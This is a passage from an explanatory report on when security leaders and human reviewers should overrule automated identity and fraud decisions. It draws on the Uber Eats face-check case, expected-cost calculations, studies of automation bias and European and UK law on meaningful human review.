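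Uber later gave a different explanation, recorded in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), an Employment Tribunals preliminary judgment on Manjang's discrimination claim. Couriers could choose between a computer check and human reviewers. Uber said Manjang had chosen the computer 36 times and passed every time. He had chosen human reviewers seven times and failed once, in December 2020, when they decided that his selfie did not match his profile photograph. According to Uber, four log-in attempts in late April, at times and places that suggested more than one user, then triggered the deactivation.

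Uber restored his access in September 2021 because it could not find the December photograph and so could not confirm the failure. It did not tell him. When it recovered the photograph, it concluded that the image was dark but probably showed him.

No tribunal tested this account or ruled on whether the checks discriminated, because the parties settled in March 2024, before a final hearing planned for that November. In *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which helped to fund the claim, blamed a failed recognition check and the automated process that followed. Uber denied that automated face verification was the cause, in a statement quoted by The Sunday Post. The judge refused to strike out the claim in 2022. In a passage quoted by ADCU, the couriers' union that also funded the case, she noted that Uber's reasons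 were inconsistent with those it had given Manjang at the time.

If Uber's account is right, the software recognised Manjang 36 times and people made the mistake. Manjang's lawyers responded that human checks can also be racially biased, and the tribunal let them add that argument to the claim. Uber admitted that his complaint went to a support team that had no access to the face-check records and never passed it on to the independent reviewers. The staff who answered him therefore could not have made an informed override on any ground.

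The case also shows how hard it is to use a group's error rate to support one person's complaint. Manjang alleged indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Under a ruling that Uber's lawyers cited, a claimant must show that the rule harmed him as well as the group, but need not prove why it has that effect. Uber replied that Manjang had never failed a computer check. In the example of the 10,000 users, 100 of the 400 rejections would have happened even at the larger group's 1% rate, and nobody could say which 100. A leader can have good grounds for changing the policy without knowing whether the disparity caused any particular rejection.

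### The argument for an ethical power

The argument for giving the security leader this power can be set out in five steps.

1. Automated identity decisions sometimes wrong people without raising the organisation's expected loss.
2. Some of these wrongs do serious harm before a court or regulator can correct them.
3. Correcting them in time takes someone who can see the evidence and get the system changed.
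4. The security leader can do both, and nobody else in the organisation is better placed.
5. She should therefore have the authority to overrule decisions on ethical grounds.

The whistleblower supports the first premise. Manjang's case supports the second, since he had no access for four and a half months and the dispute lasted almost three years. It also supports the third, because the support team had neither the records nor the power to act on them.

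The fourth premise is the weak one. A CISO is well placed to act because she can usually obtain the logs and get the system changed, which a lawyer or an ethics officer often cannot do. But that does not make her the best judge of whether a decision wrongs someone.

Another argument for allowing ethical grounds is candour. If a CISO may cite only risk, she will be tempted to describe every ethical concern as a threat to the company's reputation, which will mislead whoever reviews her overrides about why she made them. Sandeep Dommari, an identity specialist writing on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, comes close to doing this. He wants the CISO to act as a "moral compass", but his stated purpose is to protect the organisation's reputation. That is a risk ground, and it would not help the engineer with the 40 files, because disclosing them would damage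 that reputation. His post is practical advice and offers no evidence that CISOs make good ethical decisions.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the CISO has no mandate to weigh the interests of customers or the public against those of the company, because the board appointed her to protect the company's information. If she admits a suspicious customer out of sympathy, other customers bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. The usual reply is that the board can approve written criteria, for example that staff may restore access when a block threatens someone's health and another proof of identity is available. This answers the objection for foreseeable cases, but it is less convincing for the whistleblower, because the people she is accusing may sit on the board that approves the criteria.

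The CISO may also lack the expertise, since she is trained in security and may know little about discrimination law or the statistics of small groups. Faced with the 4% rejection rate, she might choose a more lenient threshold, see complaints halve and believe that she had fixed the disparity. Sharing the decision with legal or ethics staff would help, and Dommari recommends governance committees that include people from law, privacy, human resources and ethics. A committee can spend a month reviewing a new algorithm, but it can't meet at 3 a.m. for the doctor, so someone has to be able to act alone in an emergency and explain herself afterwards.

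Her interests may also conflict with her duty. She may have chosen the face check herself, so a policy override would mean admitting she chose badly. The executives she reports to may want the engineer silenced, or the engineer's files may concern her own department. Sharing the decision with a second person helps only if that person is independent of her and of the managers involved, which rules out a company lawyer whose job is to defend the company against the engineer's allegations.

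The objection about unequal treatment is harder to answer. A discretionary power tends to help people who can reach the person who holds it. If two employees fail the same check, the one who knows the CISO will probably be back at work first. Among the 1,300 rejected users, those who write persuasive complaints will do better than those who give up. Written criteria reduce this favouritism, and so does a policy override that covers everyone in the same position.

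Publishing the reasons for override decisions lets the next person point to an earlier case and ask for the same treatment. It would also make it harder for an organisation to change its explanation in court. But impostors can learn from detailed reasons which story works, and the details can reveal who a whistleblower is. An organisation could instead publish the type of case, the principle it applied and the number of requests it granted and refused.

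These replies support a narrower power than the argument claims. The CISO should be able to suspend a decision on ethical grounds when waiting would cause serious harm, and to propose changes to a policy that treats a group unfairly. Someone independent should then confirm or reverse the suspension, and legal or ethics staff should have to agree to the policy change. In the engineer's case, the CISO could preserve the files and logs, stop managers from using the risk score to discipline the engineer, and send the case to an outside lawyer. The CISO would not have to decide alone whether to restore access to the files.

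## When overruling the machine improves the decision

A security leader who lifts a block can rarely be sure whether she is correcting a false rejection or creating a false acceptance, so she has to weigh the likelihood and cost of each error. The calculation below includes only the organisation's costs, so it leaves out the ethical grounds for an override.

### The expected-cost rule

Let q be the probability that a blocked session is hostile. Lifting the block does damage only if the session is hostile, so the expected cost of lifting it is q × the cost of a breach. Keeping the block does damage only if the session is legitimate, so the expected cost of keeping it is (1 − q) × the cost of a wrongful block. The leader should lift the block when

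q × breach cost < (1 − q) × block cost

Solving for q gives the cut-off, q*, below which an override pays:

q* = block cost / (block cost + breach cost)

If a breach and a wrongful block do equal harm, the cut-off for blocking is 50%. A breach usually does far more harm, which lowers the cut-off.

Suppose a company handles 100,000 sign-ins, of which 20 are hostile. Its software blocks 90% of the hostile ones, or 18, and 0.5% of the rest, or about 500. Only 18 of the 518 blocks are correct, so q, the share of blocks that are correct, is about 3.5%. A leader who learned that more than 96% of blocked sign-ins were legitimate might well want to lift most of the blocks.

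If a wrongful block costs $2,000 and a breach costs $198,000, a block is worth keeping when the chance that it prevents a breach is above 2,000 / 200,000, or 1%. For a typical block that chance is 3.5%, so lifting it has an expected cost of about $6,900, against about $1,900 for keeping it. At these costs, the blocks should stand by default, even though most of them affect innocent people.

Now suppose the help desk calls each blocked user on the number in the personnel file and asks her to confirm the sign-in. 95% of legitimate users pass this check, as do 10% of attackers, perhaps because they have also taken over the phone number. About 475 legitimate users and 1.8 attackers pass, so q for someone who passes is 1.8 / 476.8, or about 0.4%. That is below the cut-off, so the leader should let these people in.

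| Treatment of the 518 blocks | Legitimate users kept out | Hostile sessions let in | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 500 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Lift them all | 0 | 18 | $3,564,000 |
| Call back and lift the block for those who pass | 25 | 1.8 | $406,400 |

At $50 each, the calls would add about $26,000. The call-back also makes the remaining blocks more accurate, because about 16 of the 41 people who fail it are attackers.

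The saving depends on how well the check separates the two groups. If attackers passed it more than about 27% of the time, q for those who passed would rise above 1% and the blocks should stand. A help desk that a confident caller can persuade one time in three therefore doesn't justify an override at these costs.

An override needs information that the software lacked. A leader who only rechecks the device, place and hour that the software has already scored has usually learned nothing new about the user, so q is still 3.5%. The new information may concern the costs instead of the person. If a lockout on the morning of a product launch costs $10,000, the cut-off rises to 4.8%, and the leader can lift a typical block without knowing anything more about the user.

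The 3.5% figure is an average, and some of the 518 sessions will be far more suspicious than others. If the software shows a risk score, the leader should start from the share of past blocks with a similar score that were hostile.

Overruling the software when it lets a session through takes much stronger evidence. Only two of the roughly 99,500 sessions it lets through are hostile. The leader would need a sign about 500 times as common among attackers as among legitimate users to raise a session's probability of being hostile to 1%. An employee's statement that she never signed in might be that strong, but vague unease about an unusual hour would not be.

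### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A reviewer who has the information may still fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A help desk that keeps a traveller locked out even though her manager has vouched for her makes an error of commission. An analyst who ignores an odd transfer because the account's risk score is low makes an error of omission.

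The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In the example above, help desk staff would deal with about 28 innocent people for every attacker. They might soon stop taking the blocks seriously, even though the blocks are worth keeping at those costs.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where a person could in principle establish the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales. A sign-in is a diagnostic case, since the person at the keyboard either is or is not the account's owner. An insider-risk score is closer to a forecast. The same security team may therefore trust automated sign-in decisions too much and insider-risk scores too little.

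Constant agreement with the machine does not prove bias, just as it didn't for the administrator who approves every removal of access. Without call-backs, a perfectly rational reviewer would uphold all 518 blocks. To prove bias, a researcher has to show that the reviewer had evidence against the machine's answer and would have acted on it if the machine had given no answer.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

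The best-known field studies date from before 2025 and cover simple scoring tools. Those tools are now outdated, but the studies include many thousands of real decisions by people who were free to overrule a score.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because turnover was costly and the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 25%.

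The researchers then looked at 445 managers who made about 91,000 hires with the test in place. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Because some managers had few green applicants, the researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible in that applicant pool. The average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location.

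The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely. Greens who were passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions from the same pools, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Managers did not seem to be trading tenure for productivity, since exceptions brought no measurable gain in output per hour, though only six firms supplied that measure.

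Few of these managers supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their exceptions were mistakes. A security leader who lifts a block and never hears of the user again has a similarly small chance of learning whether that decision was a mistake.

An average can hide people who are good at overruling an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges individually, using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

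A lenient judge releases more people and so tends to see more misconduct, even if she chooses them well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. In terms of the cost rule, this separates a judge's skill at estimating q from her view of the costs. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released many more defendants than others.

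The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm, while the rest did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. The two groups had similar years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of information outside the algorithm seems to have set them apart. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after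 hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A security team would make a similar mistake if it blocked every traveller for a week because the last intruder had signed in from a hotel.

Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on these mechanisms suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on the results. But it fits the call-back example, in which the override improves the decision only because the phone call adds a fact.

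### The reviewer's own costs

A reviewer may also apply a different cut-off from the one that suits the organisation, because errors have different consequences for her. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

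Public attention can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

Suppose a CISO expects to lose her job if she lets in someone who causes a breach, but to hear little about users she wrongly blocks. She might act as though a breach cost ten times what it actually costs the company. Her cut-off for blocking users would then be a risk of about 0.1% instead of 1%, and she would block the users who had passed the call-back, whose risk is 0.4%. The company would lose money because she was too cautious, even though nobody had misjudged the risk.

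### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied Allegheny County, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault then gave the software wrong inputs, mostly zeros returned from a database, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been. After excluding reports on which staff had no discretion, they studied 11,802.

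Staff used the scores, and after the software arrived they investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones. But they also seemed to notice many of the errors in the scores. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one shown, against about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of families whose scores were too low led to services, compared with 15% for the others, which suggests that staff had picked out families who needed help.

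They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overruling the mark, though the study could not test this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to information explains much of the result. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct figures when the software was reading zeros. They had also learned to judge reports before the software existed, and staff trained with a score from the start might do worse. Because the study analyzed past events rather than an experiment, it cannot show how much each factor mattered.

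Some identity systems fail in a similar way. If a broken link to the personnel system makes an employee look like a stranger, a reviewer who can open the personnel record can see the error. At Uber Eats, by contrast, the support staff who answered Pa Edrissa Manjang could not see the face-check records.

### Face matching after the algorithm has answered

An algorithm's answer can affect a reviewer's judgement even when she has both photographs in front of her. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried the label "same" for half of the labelled group and "different"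 for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

| Label shown | Different people accepted as the same | Same person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Comparing the two rates separates the volunteers' ability from their caution. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such tasks, assumes that each pair of faces gives the viewer an impression of similarity, and that she answers "same" when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Howard and colleagues found no significant change in the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, which should have fallen if the labels had distracted them from the faces. But volunteers who had read "same person" had a lower threshold, so they needed less resemblance to answer "same".

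The label influenced volunteers equally whether they were told it came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted a computer's. A leader therefore cannot assume that a sceptical reviewer will be uninfluenced by the label. Good overall accuracy does not prove that reviewers are judging independently either, since the volunteers got about three-quarters of the pairs right with or without labels.

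These participants were members of the public filling in a paper survey, with nothing at stake. But harder conditions seem to strengthen the effect. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces wore masks. A 2025 experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people also relied more on automation when they had to hurry. It also describes earlier work in which participants followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them.

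Ideally, a reviewer would correct the algorithm's mistakes and accept its answer when she is the one who is wrong, so that the pair did better than either alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 study, reports that the few experiments on such pairs found that they fell far short of this. One remedy is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the algorithm's. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance, but explanations from the algorithm can increase it unless they make its answer easy to check.

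### Microsoft's trials with analysts and administrators

The closest recent evidence on security staff comes from Microsoft, which sells the products it tested. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial in which 167 professional security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 52 worked alone, 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasoning, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

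The agent had made no mistakes on the emails chosen for the trial, so Bono created some. Each analyst's queue of 25 included one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict. The analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong with the agent | Analysts wrong without it |
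|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the top two rows are too small to be statistically reliable. Analysts spent longer on malicious emails when they had the agent, so the paper's abstract says they did not rubber-stamp its "malicious" verdicts. The abstract does not mention the bottom row. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working alone. This is an error of omission, as described earlier. Most of the analysts working alone caught the attack, so the emails contained enough evidence to detect it.

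The agent's verdicts seem to have shifted the analysts' threshold, as the labels did in the face-matching study. On emails that the agent cleared, analysts who saw its verdict missed more attacks but raised far fewer false alarms. Whether they did worse overall depends on how much more harm a missed attack does than a false alarm. In the trial, analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Based on the percentages in the table, for 19 harmless emails and one attack, all cleared by the agent, assisted analysts would average 18.5 points and unaided analysts 15.7. If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the sign-in example, the unaided analysts did better. The two groups do equally well if it is about 14 times as harmful, and that ratio would be higher if the agent wrongly cleared fewer attacks.

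Bono concludes instead that people should not review the emails the agent clears at all. Microsoft's product already closes these cases automatically, and he argues that analysts would mostly agree with it anyway. Skipping them saves so much time that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group, assuming the agent made no mistakes, and about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. But then no person checks the attacks that the agent wrongly clears. A security leader could instead have analysts judge a sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. They would raise more false alarms, but in the trial unaided analysts caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had missed.

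The other trial is closer to the policies behind automated identity decisions. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 identity administrators from a freelance marketplace and gave 79 of them an AI agent that suggests changes to access policies. Participants worked in a simulated version of Microsoft Entra on tasks that included merging overlapping policies and finding which recommended protections the organisation lacked. Administrators with the agent scored 48% higher overall than those without it, and took 43% less time to reach a given level of accuracy.

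The agent clearly helped administrators search for missing protections. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46, where 1 would mean finding every gap without naming any false ones, but the assisted administrators still got much of this task wrong. Bono and colleagues did not measure over-reliance, so we cannot tell from the trial whether an administrator would have noticed a bad suggestion. A leader needs to know this before treating an administrator's approval as a safeguard.

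Software can also help a reviewer by giving her evidence instead of a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that two researchers built while working inside a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. They had seen analysts repeatedly collect the same evidence from several systems, then decide using local knowledge that none of those systems held. The companion gathered the evidence and drafted the report, and the analyst made the decision. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study, so those who did were not a typical group.

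### From these studies to security leaders

None of these studies included a CISO. They mostly concern people who judged individual cases, whereas a security leader's most important overrides change a policy. The studies give no direct evidence on how well anyone makes that kind of decision. The judges and screeners could see facts about a person that the software lacked, which gave them an advantage. A leader considering whether to suspend a detection rule needs different facts, such as a sample of recent blocks and what happened to the users.

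Base rates differ too. About one in six defendants released in the bail study missed court or were arrested again, while only one in 5,000 sign-ins in the example is hostile. When attacks are that rare, most of the alarms that even a skilled reviewer upholds will be false, and she may lose patience with them in a way that a judge would not.

Attackers also adapt. Job applicants may try to impress a manager, but few test the firm's exceptions every day to see which excuse works. If attackers learn that the help desk accepts a call from a particular number, a larger share of them will pass the call-back, and an override that saved money in January may lose money by June. The leader therefore has to keep measuring how well her extra information separates attackers from legitimate users.

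The finding that probably carries over best is that people differ greatly in their skill at overruling, and that we can't tell who has it from their experience or how often they overrule. In security, judging that skill from outcomes takes a long time. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases, and a CISO who personally lifts 20 blocks a year would need five years to reach 100. If she lifted 20 blocks at random from the 518 in the example, she would have about a 49% chance of letting in no attacker. With the call-back, the chance would be about 93%. A year without a breach is therefore weak evidence that her overrides were sound, and anyone judging them would learn more from what she knew when she made each one.

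## What the law requires before human review counts

Under European data protection law, too, whether human review counts depends on what the reviewer could see and do, not on how often she is right. The main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators treat this right as a ban, so it applies even when the person affected doesn't invoke it.

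GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives the three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

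The legal effect of a review therefore depends on when it happens. If the reviewer has a real part in the decision before it takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If she steps in afterwards, as most people who override software do, her review is only a safeguard, which helps the organisation only if it already had an exception. Suppose a bank's software closes an account on Friday and an analyst reopens it on Monday. Friday's closure was still a solely automated decision, and it was unlawful unless an exception applied.

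The GDPR has no separate exception for security. Its preamble mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service as purposes for which a law might authorise automated decisions, but the bank still needs a law that does so. The contract exception is also hard to use if something less drastic would work, such as holding one payment while a person looks at it.

Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects. European regulators' joint guidelines give cancelling a contract and refusing credit as examples, and treat a lasting effect as a sign of significance. The rule probably covers a hotel employee who loses her job because of a three-week block, but probably not one who misses an hour's work.

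### Authority, competence and information

Under the same guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), says a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide whether facts outside the algorithm matter. The AP gives the example of an algorithm that reports fraud because an amount is unusually large, when a person would see at once that someone had misplaced a comma.

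In another of its examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. The reviewers can still formally change each result, but the instruction takes away much of their authority to do so. A CISO who told her analysts to keep their dismissals of risk below 2% would create the same problem.

Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be senior. An analyst who can open the evidence, ask the user a question and lift the block is more likely to count as a meaningful reviewer than a CISO who signs a list of 300 closures. A help desk that resets logins without seeing the evidence can change the result but lacks the information to assess it, so its involvement wouldn't count either.

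Formal authority can also fail in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could override it, but heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore recommends that a reviewer's task description state her power to override, that she be able to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal, and that there be a procedure for settling disagreements between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. The checklist is a self-assessment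 for EU institutions and does not test legal compliance, but a company could easily adopt these provisions.

### Uber, Ola and suspected fraud

Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud by drivers, and two employees had to agree to close an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment. The Amsterdam district court accepted this as human involvement. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, adds that the two employees had to follow internal protocols.

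On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the AI Incident Database. Staff in Krakow had made the decisions remotely, the drivers had no chance to be heard, and Uber had not made the staff's qualifications clear. The database's summary clearly favours the drivers, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from an EU research agency, also reports that the court rejected Uber's defence that a human was in the loop.

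Involving a second employee did not make Uber's human review sufficient. Two people who apply the same protocol to the same software output, without hearing from the driver, add little that one would not. Uber could not show that either employee could have reached a different answer, or for what reasons. An organisation that wants its human review to count must therefore be able to prove, perhaps years later, who the reviewers were and what they considered.

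The drivers had asked for information about the decisions, and the finding strengthened their right to it. Uber did not comply in full. According to Eurofound, the court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

The Ola judgment, given on the same day, concerned access to data, not closed accounts. Drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company, wanted to see data including their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that these were used in automated decisions about work and pay. The court rejected the argument that disclosing fraud allegations would undermine the platforms' security and expose trade secrets. A CISO's concern that explaining a fraud score could help thieves is real, but she can't assume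 that a court will accept it as sufficient reason to refuse.

In August 2026 the AP went further and fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, explains that even temporary deactivations for suspected fraud counted as automated decisions, because no human was involved and blocked drivers could not earn. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed an account for fraud without human review. By the regulator's reasoning, that would not help, because the suspension was itself a decision, made before any human review.

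Many security systems also block first and investigate later. The Uber decision does not make every such block unlawful, since few of them stop anyone from earning. The decision also came from a regulator, not a court, and Uber is contesting it. About 40% of the GDPR fines announced so far, by value, are under challenge or have failed in court, according to an analysis cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

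In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the new text would let an organisation automate a decision even if a human could have made it. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

### When a score is already the decision

Uber made both the assessment and the decision. Often, though, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, which makes it less obvious whose decision needs human review. The EU Court of Justice addressed this question in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

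A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA reported a poor score for her. When she asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

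The Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates an applicant's score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score to make, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to answer the applicant's questions, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score worked.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells identity or fraud scores. Suppose it gives a bank 1,000 high-risk scores in a month, and the bank's analysts close 990 of the accounts. The vendor might be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though an analyst closed each account. The court did not explain how to distinguish strong reliance from frequent, well-founded agreement, so a bank would want records of what its analysts checked.

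The ruling caused alarm in Dutch government, which uses automated risk selection in tax and customs. The AP's advice of October 2024 is summarised in an answer to parliament from the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house. It allows an authority to select cases automatically, without a specific law, if the authority uses the result only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. Meaningful human handling must come before any consequences for the person, and further conditions apply. A bank that followed this advice could automatically open an investigation in response to a fraud flag, but it would need human handling, or an exception, before it closed the account.

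### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed this part of it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

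The new articles still apply only to decisions that are significant and solely automated. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". An organisation may now make many such decisions if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank with a lawful basis for using the data could therefore close an account automatically on Friday and meet its duties by properly reviewing the decision on Monday.

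This makes the person who can override a decision more important in the UK than in the EU, because she is often the first human the customer reaches. It also makes a weak override more harmful. A support team without access to the records, like the one that answered Pa Edrissa Manjang at Uber Eats, would hardly provide useful human intervention, even under the looser rule.

According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a decision counts as automated unless a human can influence it before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. Reviewing a decision only after it has taken effect therefore does not make it a human decision.

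Stricter rules still apply to special category data, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes. This includes health data and biometric data used to identify someone, so it covers face checks. Similarly, in the EU, even if an exception to Article 22 applies, an organisation may not base the decision on such data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An employer will struggle to rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. A company has a stronger claim to consent if it lets people choose a security key instead of a face check.

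The ICO published its draft guidance on automated decision-making and profiling on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is unsurprising while the main guidance on the new test is still a draft.

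### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended use and reserves its main duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state using a stop button or similar procedure.

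Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. If a vendor supplies an override button but an employer forbids its analysts to press it, the employer breaches Article 26 even though the vendor may have complied with Article 14.

Neither article requires a person to decide each case. A system that makes 200,000 decisions a day can comply with the AI Act if trained people watch it and can intervene. Its decisions may still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company can't assume that complying with the AI Act satisfies that article too.

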